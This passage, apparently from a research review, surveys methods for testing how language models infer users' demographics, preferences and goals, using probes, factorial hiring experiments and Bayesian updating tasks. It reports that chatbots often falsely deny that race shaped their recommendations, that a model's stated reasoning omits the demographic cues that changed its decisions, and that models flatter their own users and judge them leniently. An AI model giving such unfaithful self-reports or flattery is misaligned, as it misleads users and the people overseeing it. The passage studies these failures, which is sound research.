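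Stereotypes are far more concentrated in templates than in what people actually write. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained probes on real conversations. They also gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, 7,481 real conversations from the PRISM dataset and asked it to choose one option for each of seven user attributes. The scores below are micro-F1, which equals the percentage correct when the model must choose exactly one option.

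| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common group, on only two of the seven attributes. Kimi often guessed the most common group too, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older. The researchers had turned off its reasoning mode to save computation, so the result may understate what it can infer. They note that language models infer demographics from social media posts well above chance, which suggests that single chats with an assistant reveal less than posts do. The probes on two smaller models also scored low, though above their baselines.

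The team appended questions about salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations. Where the salaries that models recommended differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other domains, groups differed by at most the equivalent of 2.5 answers out of 50. Recommended salaries varied much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

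Topic was the best predictor of these individual differences. A regression on topic, emotion, readability, demographics and other features explained 78% of the variance in Llama's salary recommendations on one dataset, and topics had the largest coefficients. Conversations about budgets, for example, lowered the recommended salary. Some effects are hard to explain by any belief about the user. For example, users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

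However, adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographics by only about 14%. The remaining group differences could reflect inference about the user, vocabulary, or differences in subject matter that the topic labels were too coarse to capture.

The results of trying to remove the differences with a prompt are consistent with the regressions. The team instructed Llama and Qwen 3.6 27B to avoid bias based on users' stated or inferred characteristics. The number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1 for political questions but stayed at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries. The salary result would be expected if those differences came from topics, because telling a model to disregard who the user is cannot remove an effect that does not depend on the user's identity.

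The results from templates and real conversations seem to conflict because they measure different things. With templates, a model counts as inferring a group if its reading moves toward a stereotype, and there is no real user to check that reading against. With real conversations, the model's inference has to match what people say about themselves. A model could infer that the user is a woman whenever a conversation is about sewing and still do poorly on real users, because most women do not bring up sewing and some men do.

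Real conversations also contain fewer cues. In a template, each of six messages contains an item chosen for its association with a group. In the larger of the two real datasets, most participants started from one of 560 preset prompts, so their opening message revealed little about them. If six real messages each favor "woman" by 1.1 to 1, together they raise the probability from 50% to 64%, whereas six 5-to-1 cues raise it to more than 99.9%. The difference between models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies included Llama 3.1 8B.

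The template results show what a model can do when a user closely fits a stereotype, whether of their own group or another. The results from real conversations suggest that such a close fit is uncommon in a single chat. A system that remembers months of conversations could accumulate many more cues, but neither study tested such a system.

### Recommendations and the user's race

Someone testing a commercial chatbot can see only its answers. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots 120,000 synthetic requests for universities or neighborhoods. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some mentioned an activity or organization associated with a racial group, and some differed only in dialect. The team then used government statistics to find the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were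 of the user's race.

Stating a race had the largest effect on the recommendations. Mentioning activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had almost none. These results weaken the case that the chatbots inferred race from hints, because dialect is the only hint that doesn't change what the request is about. If a student mentions volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities, a model may suggest historically Black colleges because the two often appear in the same texts, without inferring anything about the student.

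When users did state their race, some models made assumptions about their racial group that were too narrow to fit most of its members. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities tested, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half. Knowing that a user is Black is not a good reason to exclude the neighborhoods where more than 90% of Black residents live.

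Recommendations for users who said they were White hardly differed from those for users who revealed nothing, and had about the same share of White residents and students. The models may therefore assume by default that a user is White. A test that looks only for changes in recommendations will miss an assumption that a model applies to everyone.

### What models report about the user

Kantharuban and colleagues also asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time. The denials were often wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied any influence, the neighborhoods it had recommended to Black users averaged 17.1% Black residents, compared with 12.5% for users who revealed nothing about their race. But not every denial was wrong, since the two figures were nearly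 identical (11.18% and 11.17%) for GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users.

Models' reports of their broader impressions of users are also unreliable. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, studied warmth and competence, which many psychologists regard as the two main dimensions of how people judge others. They had three small models write messages from users with specified traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then prompted the same models for their impression of the user. The prompts referred to the user either as "me" or as the author of a text.

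| Model | Warmth, "me" | Warmth, "the author" | Competence, "me" | Competence, "the author" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 65.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47.7% | 74.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The figures show how often the reported impression matched the specified trait, and guessing would give about 50%. When asked about "me", the models nearly always called the user warm and competent. Versions without instruction training did not do this consistently, so the tendency may come from the training that makes models polite assistants. A tester without access to activations can easily improve the test by asking about "the author of the following text" instead of the current user.

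Linear probes recovered the specified traits more consistently than the models' own reports did, with accuracies of 80% to 90% for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. The probes also beat a classifier that only counted words. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the low-competence messages contained more slang and informal spelling, which a text-only classifier that also counts short strings of letters, like the one Garg used, would detect better.

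Among 2,000 real opening messages, those the probes scored higher on warmth and competence got better answers, as rated by a larger model, and those scored low on competence got answers with more hedging. The model's impression of the user could cause these differences, but so could the message itself, since a vague or confused question is harder to answer well whoever asks it.

Deas and McKeown's comparison of dialects comes closer to isolating what the models infer about the author, because it used pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American Language and one in the English typical of White Americans. The probes gave the African American Language versions much lower scores for competence and slightly lower scores for warmth. Topic cannot explain this result, but style could, since the probes had learned to associate informal language with low competence. It remains unclear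 whether the models infer anything about who the author is.

### Controls that separate the topic from the person

A change in a probe's output or a model's answer counts as inference about the user only if the subject matter and wording alone could not produce it. The first control is a text-only classifier like Garg's, trained on the same conversations as the probe. The probe's accuracy supports a claim about the model only if it exceeds the classifier's.

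The tester should also leave out one topic at a time when training the probe, then test it on that topic. A probe for "woman" that fails on conversations about car repair has probably learned to recognize clothing and cooking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with probes for a model's own preferences among tasks. After removing the best direction from the activations, the researchers could still train a new probe that worked nearly as well on familiar topics, but its accuracy fell sharply on new ones because it had learned features of the individual topics.

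If a model infers that a user is Black and acts on that inference, a name, a dialect and an outright statement should change its answers in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found only moderate correlations between the changes these hints produced, and the differences between groups varied in direction as well as size from hint to hint. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six kinds of hint and found that explicit ones produced stronger bias than implicit ones. A result from a single kind of hint, such as names, therefore cannot support a general claim about how a model treats a group.

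The probe that labeled every user a child shows that testers also need neutral conversations of the same length. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) documents a related problem with directions that separate factual from nonfactual answers. Even if a probe works on the first message, the tester needs to check it again at every later point where they use it.

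For commercial chatbots, the tester should use a new account for each simulated user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) did this with ChatGPT because opinions saved in its memory affected answers to other questions in later chats. Users can read saved memories and delete wrong ones, which they can't do with activations.

Each of the following changes to the test should have different effects depending on what the model is doing:

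| Change | If the topic causes the shift | If the model infers something about the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about clothing design for a sister | The reading still moves toward "woman" | The reading moves much less |
| The same topic comes from users of different groups | Later answers are the same | Later answers differ by group |
| A name or dialect replaces the topical hint | The shift disappears or changes direction | A similar shift appears |
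| The user corrects the model and stays on the topic | The correction has little effect | The reading and later answers follow the correction |

The timing of the user's correction needs more study. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández always placed the user's statement before the cues, but real users are more likely to correct a model after noticing a wrong assumption. The tester should place the same statement at the beginning of some conversations and at the end of others, then continue each for several rounds. If the correction works only when it is the most recent message, the user will have to keep repeating it.

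## Testing whether personal evidence outweighs a social category in judgments of people

When a model judges someone described in a prompt, rather than its own user, the tester can vary the person's group and record independently.

### The factorial design

A factorial experiment includes every combination of its variables. The full version of this experiment varies the group (A or B), the record (good or bad) and how much the record reveals. The group effect is the difference in ratings between people who differ only in their group, and the record effect is the difference in ratings between people who differ only in whether their record is good or bad.

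This table shows the ratings of a hypothetical model that follows Kelley's shrinkage formula. The groups average 52 and 48. A good record scores 80 and a bad one scores 20. The reliability is 0.25 for a short anecdote and 0.75 for years of appraisals.

| Record | A, good | B, good | A, bad | B, bad | Group effect | Record effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 48 | 52 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
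| Anecdote | 59 | 56 | 44 | 41 | 3 | 15 |
| Appraisals | 73 | 72 | 28 | 27 | 1 | 45 |

A model that relied on stereotype lookup would give the ratings in the first row every time.

The size of the record effect depends on how far apart the tester sets the good and bad records, so the fact that it is many times larger than the group effect means little. The fall in the group effect from 4 to 1 is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on that choice.

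The tester should include middling records and ask for numerical ratings. If a record is so strong that the model hires everyone who has it, the test will show no group effect even if the model is biased. With yes-or-no decisions, a small difference in ratings changes the outcome only for candidates near the threshold, so the same bias can look large or negligible depending on how many candidates are borderline.

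### Trust in people with described qualities

Lerman and Dover came close to this design in *A closer look at how large language models 'trust' humans* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, 2026). They used five scenarios that called for a decision about trusting someone. They described the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, three qualities that psychologists consider the basis of trust, and varied the person's age, gender and religion. They then compared the decisions of several language models with those of human participants.

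In most cases, the person's qualities strongly predicted how much a model trusted them, and the same was broadly true of people's judgments. Age, gender and religion still shifted some decisions, especially financial ones. The Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*, which summarizes the work, calls the models' judgments more rigid and less nuanced than people's. In some cases, neither the qualities nor the demographics predicted the decision well. A small demographic effect in those cases does not indicate individualized judgment, because the model barely responded to the person.

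When a description makes it clear that a person is high or low in a quality, the model has little to infer, so a strong effect of that quality is unsurprising. The experiment compares the effects of qualities and demographics, but because the high and low descriptions are about equally informative, it can't show whether demographics matter less as the evidence improves. Adding vague descriptions would test that.

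### Resumes with fixed qualifications

Hiring studies usually hold a candidate's qualifications fixed and vary only the signs of group membership. They measure the group effect only when a full resume provides plenty of evidence about the person, which should make the effect small.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real resumes under names that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added the name, location and culture of a real company, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering,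 but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men. A stereotype of Black people or women as less competent would have the opposite effect, so a group effect does not necessarily come from a low expectation of the person. Training may have taught the models to favor these groups in hiring decisions, regardless of how well they predict the candidates would perform. A tester can separate predictions about performance from hiring preferences by asking both how well the candidate would perform and whether to interview them.

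The bias did not appear in the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed on 63 resumes when only the demographic signal differed, but race and gender never came up in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks also edited the activations of four open models. They averaged each model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the scaled difference between the averages as a direction for race, *u*. While the model screened resumes, they replaced each activation vector *v* with:

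*v − (v · u − b)u*

Here *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The same edit for gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all cases, and usually to below 1.

The edit also worked on resumes that indicated race only through a college. Some mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the edit removed most of that bias. The direction came from a separate set of texts that signaled race by name, so the edit probably would not have removed a preference for the colleges themselves. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

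Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the cues that remain when an employer removes names from resumes in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They generated 100 resumes for real jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. When asked to classify the candidates, the models identified ethnicity with a macro-F1 of at least 0.925 and gender with at least 0.911. This shows that the models can infer these attributes, but not that they do so while screening resumes.

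In one test, 18 models chose between each resume variant and the same resume without the added details. The win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 points on average, with Chinese men usually doing best and Indian candidates worst. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not reliably reduce this gap. It narrowed for some models and widened for others, and the average rose to 7.2 points.

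Adding personal details affected win rates more than the group those details suggested. A model's average win rate across all the variants typically differed from 50% by about 10 percentage points, although the details were supposed to be irrelevant to the job. Some may have been relevant, since membership of a robotics club suggests a technical interest as well as a gender.

Tan and colleagues addressed this objection with resumes that differed only in the stated language. All four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often. None of the job advertisements required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so the preference could reflect a reasonable inference that Mandarin would help with colleagues and customers. Neutralizing a direction for ethnicity, as Karvonen and Marks did for race, would help show how much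 of the preference depends on ethnicity itself.

### Biases about groups that do not differ

A tester rarely knows what a model learned about real groups in training, or how much of it is true. Wu, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) by inventing four groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model fills jobs in a fictional city for 40 rounds. Each round has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The model chooses an applicant, then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the prompt does not reveal this.

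The jobs belong to four types, depending on whether people see those who do them as warm and as competent. Doctors count as both and janitors as neither. The stratification index measures how far each group ends up in particular types of job:

*index = 2 − average of H(group)*

*H* is the entropy, in bits, of a group's distribution over the four types. It is 2 if the group is spread evenly and 0 if all its members have the same type of job. If every group is split evenly between two types, the index is 1.

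| Who assigns the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which chance rarely spreads evenly. Newer and larger models stratified more. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports the same trend in tests that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The jobs each group got varied between runs about as much as they did with human participants, so the models were mostly reacting to early successes and failures rather than to the groups' names.

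A model can stratify hiring without believing that the groups differ. Any assignment of jobs produces 36 successful hires on average, so a model told to maximize successes can repeat whatever worked first without lowering its expected total. When Wu and colleagues added diversity to the stated goal, almost all the models stratified less than random assignment does, which suggests that much of the stratification came from the original goal.

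A variant with real group differences gives more direct evidence about belief. Each group was best at one type of job, succeeding 90% of the time, while the other groups succeeded 75% to 85% of the time. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 did not help. But the task is hard, and an observer who spread 80 hires evenly and named the group with the best results would be right only about 39% of the time. The models learned less than they could have, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with perfect accuracy suggests.

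Wu and colleagues also tested whether information about individuals reduces stratification when models assign refugees from several ethnic groups to cities. Listing each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Most models came close to random assignment, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7 on the index.

Hair color and tattoo shape also lowered the index, by 0.42, which is more than half as much. Much of the earlier reduction therefore came from the model having any additional details to respond to, rather than from personal evidence displacing a category. Age and education are also group attributes. A model could start sorting people into cities by education, and an index of ethnic stratification would not detect it. A stronger test would give each applicant a personal track record that predicts success, and vary its length.

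### Neutral answers and judgments about users

A model may have learned to give neutral answers when a prompt makes the category obvious. Wu and colleagues found that models with better scores on BBQ, a standard benchmark for social bias, stratified the invented groups more. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with simple prompts but substantial bias with realistic ones. So finding no group effect on a short prompt that names someone's race is weak evidence that the model judges people individually.

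The direction of bias also differs between studies. The models in the American hiring study favored Black candidates and women, while those in the Singapore study tended to favor Chinese and White men. This may be because developers trained models more thoroughly against familiar American forms of discrimination, but the studies also used different models, jobs and cues. Indirect cues alone don't explain the difference, since the models in the American study also favored Black candidates when only a college indicated race. A tester can repeat one factorial experiment with the same records, first naming the group, then implying it, then replacing it with an invented one.

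Judging a described person is also easier than modeling a user, because the prompt contains the relevant facts together with a request for a judgment. In a conversation, the model has to identify a remark as evidence about the user, connect it with earlier remarks and apply it while working on something else. A model that weighs a resume well could still fail at this. Politeness also complicates the comparison, because a model may praise its user but judge the same facts about a stranger more critically, as Deas and McKeown found for warmth and competence.

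A tester can check whether the results carry over to the model's own user by putting the same evidence in the first person. In one version, the prompt describes a bakery owner who has never missed a loan payment and asks how much a bank should lend her. In the other, the user mentions owning the bakery and the payment history in separate messages, then asks how large a loan to apply for. The tester varies the owner's social group and payment record in both. If a longer record reduces the effect of the owner's group in the first version but not in the second, the model can weigh personal evidence but doesn't do so for its user.

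## Measuring how a model revises its picture of a user's preferences and goals

The most direct test of whether a language model has an individualized user model is how it updates its predictions about the user. Predictions from a group prior are the same after fifty messages as after one, whereas a model of a particular person adjusts its predictions with each piece of evidence, according to the strength of that evidence, and changes them back if later evidence points the other way.

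### The flight-recommendation task

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models act as booking assistants for simulated travelers. In each of five rounds, the model receives the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The traveler then reveals which flight they wanted. Travelers never state their preferences, so the model can learn them only from these choices.

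Each traveler has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. On price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The traveler multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. The weights allow 624 possible travelers, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

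With so few possible travelers, a program can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would conclude. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 travelers as equally likely. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule:

*p(type | all choices) = p(latest choice | type) × p(type | earlier choices) / p(latest choice | earlier choices)*

The result becomes the starting estimate for the next round. The Bayesian Assistant then averages the weights of the remaining possible travelers in proportion to their probability and recommends the flight that scores highest.

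### Two rounds by hand

These simulated travelers never make mistakes, so a single choice can rule out a type. Real people are less consistent. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people as travelers, the participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. The following example uses invented numbers and allows for this inconsistency.

Suppose 80% of travelers care most about price and 20% care most about speed. Each round offers a cheap flight, a fast flight and one in between. Travelers in both groups choose the flight that fits their own priority 70% of the time, the one that fits the other group's priority 20% and the one in between 10%.

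- **Round 1.** The user picks the fast flight. The probability that they are speed-minded rises from 20% to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = **47%**.
- **Round 2.** The user picks the fast flight again. The probability rises to (0.7 × 0.47) / (0.7 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.53) = **75%**.

The best recommendation is still the cheap flight after round 1 but becomes the fast flight after round 2. If the user had picked the cheap flight in round 2, the estimate would have returned to 20%. If they had picked the middle flight, it would have stayed at 47%, because both types of user choose it equally often.

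Models can depart from this ideal in several ways. The table shows the estimated probability that the user is speed-minded if they choose the fast flight twice and then the cheap one:

| Pattern | After fast | After fast again | After cheap | Recommendation after two fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal updating | 47% | 75% | 47% | Fast |
| Stuck on the prior | 20% | 20% | 20% | Cheap |
| Overreacting to the last turn (counts the latest choice twice) | 75% | 91% | 20% | Fast |
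| Forgetting (uses only the prior and the latest choice) | 47% | 47% | 7% | Cheap |
| Knowing without acting | 47% | 75% | 47% | Cheap |

If a model still makes the wrong recommendation after a user has chosen the fast option twice, it may have stayed with its prior, updated and then lost the information, or inferred the preference but not used it. The recommendation is the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart a tester needs the model's estimate of the preference after every round, obtained with a direct question or a probe.

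### Accuracy before and after training

These are the shares of correct recommendations on the new sets of flights, where guessing would give 33%:

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on travelers' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
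| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

People who played the assistant for 48 of the travelers improved from 39% to 47%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that untuned models often stop improving after one round. This fits the small models well, but Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than half the Bayesian Assistant's gain.

Gemma seems to stay close to its prior about a traveler's preferences. Thirty rounds did not improve its accuracy, and neither did more informative choices. It was less accurate for travelers whose preferences differed more from that prior. In one example, Gemma kept assigning high probability to preferences that the traveler's choices had already ruled out.

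When real people played the travelers, the untuned models did well from the start but did not improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a good guess about travelers in general is often right about a particular one. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes untuned models falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. A test with only typical users could therefore give a high score to a model that learns nothing about them. The test needs to include users with unusual preferences, such as someone who likes long layovers.

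Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations worked better than training on the correct answers. The recommendations were often wrong in early rounds, but they showed the model what to conclude from incomplete evidence. Random errors did not have this benefit. Gemma reached only 45% when trained on correct answers with random mistakes mixed in. The improvement from Bayesian training also carried over to tasks outside the training data. Final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. So even a small model can learn to update without a change to its size or architecture.

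### Separating beliefs from choices

A correct recommendation does not prove that the model has the right belief about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied the same trained models and separated three things:

- **Best action:** the flight the model recommends.
- **Choice policy:** the probability it assigns to each of the three flights.
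- **Beliefs:** the probability it assigns to each possible preference of the traveler.

Different beliefs can produce the same policy, and different policies can produce the same best action, so the researchers tested beliefs, policies and actions separately. They read the model's beliefs from its activations with linear probes, then put those beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula to find out what the model would recommend if it used them correctly.

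| Gemma 2 9B | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendation agrees with the Bayesian Assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Recommendation calculated from its decoded beliefs agrees | 86% | 78% |
| Recommendation responds correctly to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |

The formula adds only 2 points for the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, so that model makes good use of its beliefs. It adds 9 points for the model trained on true choices, so that model encodes information about the traveler that it does not fully use.

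The last row comes from an intervention on the activations. Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged activations from conversations that strongly implied a preference, such as one for short flights, and blended the average into the model's activations across eight layers and 33 tokens. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied that it should, and stayed the same otherwise. Random vectors of the same size barely changed the answers. In the upper layers, probes could still detect the beliefs, but inserting new ones had no effect.

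The untuned Gemma also fails to use its own estimates of the traveler's preferences when it recommends flights. Qiu and colleagues asked it to rate the preferences and calculated recommendations from its ratings. These were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the flights Gemma recommended itself. When the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's estimates in the prompt, the accuracy of the calculated recommendations rose to 62%, but that of Gemma's own stayed at 38%. Gemma's flat accuracy therefore has at least two causes, inaccurate estimates and a failure to use them, so correcting the estimates alone would not be enough.

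### Too little change, too much, and forgetting

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tracked the estimates of seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as evidence arrived one piece at a time. In the simplest task, a model watches 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal estimate is:

*p(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)*

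After 75 heads in 100 flips, this gives 74.5%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were more responsive but often moved too far toward 0% or 100%.

Another task concerns users directly. The model sees descriptions of four types of moviegoer, then up to 50 ratings by a new user, with the movies' titles and genres hidden. It estimates the user's type and predicts their rating of another movie. The table shows how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is complete disagreement:

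| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were closer to the ideal when inferring the user's type but further from it when predicting the next rating. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average rating for a movie, while the ideal calculation used the full spread of ratings. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the average would score badly even if its guess were sensible. Still, some models predicted better when reminded of the type they had inferred, which suggests that they had not fully used that inference.

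Forgetting becomes visible when a model must keep its guesses consistent with a long history. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) used the game 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden person or thing by asking questions. GPT-4o often proposed answers that contradicted earlier replies, and did so more as the history grew. A tester can check for the same problem by listing everything the user has revealed and counting how many of the model's later suggestions conflict with it.

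Much of this evidence comes from older models that answered immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models on identifying fictional proteins from experimental results. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were far from an ideal observer's after only a few experiments. With reasoning, they nearly matched the ideal observer's on the simpler version of the task, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the ideal observer did. By contrast, asking the older Gemma 2 to think step by step about flights had raised its accuracy only from 37% to 39%.

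A tester should therefore turn reasoning on before concluding that a current model cannot update its beliefs. But the protein task gave the model the prior and the probability of every result, which a conversation with a real user does not.

### Bias toward the user in conversation

BayesBench also tested whether models judge the same evidence differently when it comes from someone they are talking to. Samanta and colleagues used 100 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one version, the tested model read the post piece by piece. In the other, a second model played the poster and revealed the same facts in conversation, while the tested model replied as an adviser.

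In conversation, models assigned a lower probability to the poster being at fault. The larger models reduced this bias as they received more evidence, but did not eliminate it. The bias produced more errors when Reddit users had blamed the poster and fewer when they had not. For most models these effects nearly canceled out, so overall accuracy would not reveal the bias.

The poster's tone affected the replies more than the verdicts. When posters blamed themselves, models pushed back against justified self-criticism in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% when posters took other tones. So a model's replies can become more flattering while its estimate of who was at fault stays the same.

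The conversation may make a model lenient because the poster is now its user, or because it reassured the poster early on and stays consistent with that reply. A tester could separate these explanations by presenting the finished conversation as a transcript between two other people and asking for a verdict. If the bias disappears, it depends on the poster being the model's own user. Conversation also made five of the seven models less accurate at judging medical urgency, even when patients described their symptoms accurately, so favoring the user may not be the only problem.

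### Users who change their minds

In the flight task, models are told that the traveler's preferences stay the same. If preferences can change, older choices should count for less, so behavior that looks like forgetting may be correct.

Suppose a model from the earlier example is 99% sure that a user is speed-minded, and the user then picks the cheap flight three times. If preferences never change, the model should still be 70% sure that the user is speed-minded. If users have a 10% chance of switching type before each choice, the estimate should fall to 15%. A tester has to decide how often simulated users change their minds before calling either estimate a mistake.

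A single unusual choice may reflect a temporary need, such as booking a cheap flight for a friend. The tester should compare users who make one exception with users who change permanently, and users who announce the change with users who only behave differently. The model should return to its earlier estimate after an exception, but if a user announces a change, it should update at once and not revert ten messages later.

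Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, built a system that keeps short-term and long-term preferences separate. During a conversation, it maintains five written hypotheses about what the user wants. After each choice, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the choice better. At the end, it merges them into a long-term memory:

*new weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × weight from this conversation*

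The value of *a* is higher when the conversation contained more useful turns and pointed more clearly to one hypothesis. The system also records the topic of each preference, so a preference for short answers about code does not automatically apply to travel advice.

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace with GPT-5 on PersonaMem-v2, the benchmark of preferences that users only hint at. After 20 turns, GPT-5 correctly predicted which response a user would choose 38% of the time with HyperTrace and 29% of the time when it saw only the last five turns. Accuracy had risen by 16 percentage points since the first turn with HyperTrace but had not improved without it.

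The difference in improvement overstates the benefit of HyperTrace. HyperTrace started at 22% and the comparison at 29%, although neither had any history to use on the first turn. With only 50 users, that initial difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also withheld older turns from GPT-5, so GPT-5's failure to improve does not show that it would ignore a full history. Because the scores average over all later turns, they do not separately measure how well either version handles a change of mind.

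### Users whose goals differ from their words

A user's request can leave out part of what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot immediately pays from a checking account and triggers overdraft fees, but the user expected it to schedule the payment on a credit card for the end of the month.

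To test whether models can infer a user's unstated goals, Sikes and Sreedharan created 500 planning problems about tasks such as stacking blocks and directing rovers. They removed some of the user's goals from the request but showed the model the plan the user had in mind. For example, if the plan includes calibrating a camera for a particular target, the user may want a picture of that target.

No model asked a question about the user's goals unless told to. This is weak evidence about ordinary chats, because the prompt asked the model to name the goals, not to help a user. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew all the goals answered them. The table shows how often the models then listed every goal correctly and added none:

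| Model and task | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B, rovers | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, blocks | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, rovers | 52% | 37% |

Asking questions helped with blocks but not with rovers. The answers often named the missing goals outright, so the improvements may reflect copying rather than inference. Some answers were wrong or misleading, and after receiving them, both models more often added goals that the user did not have. A better test would use real people and score the model's questions separately from its use of the answers.

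Choudhury and colleagues score a question by its expected information gain, the average amount the answer would reduce uncertainty about the user. In the flight example, after the user has chosen one fast flight, a reliable answer to "Do you care more about price or speed?" provides 1.0 bit, while watching the user choose another flight provides only 0.2 bits. But if users misreport their priorities a fifth of the time, the answer provides only 0.3 bits, and asking is only slightly better than watching.

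## Testing how a model combines several attributes of one person

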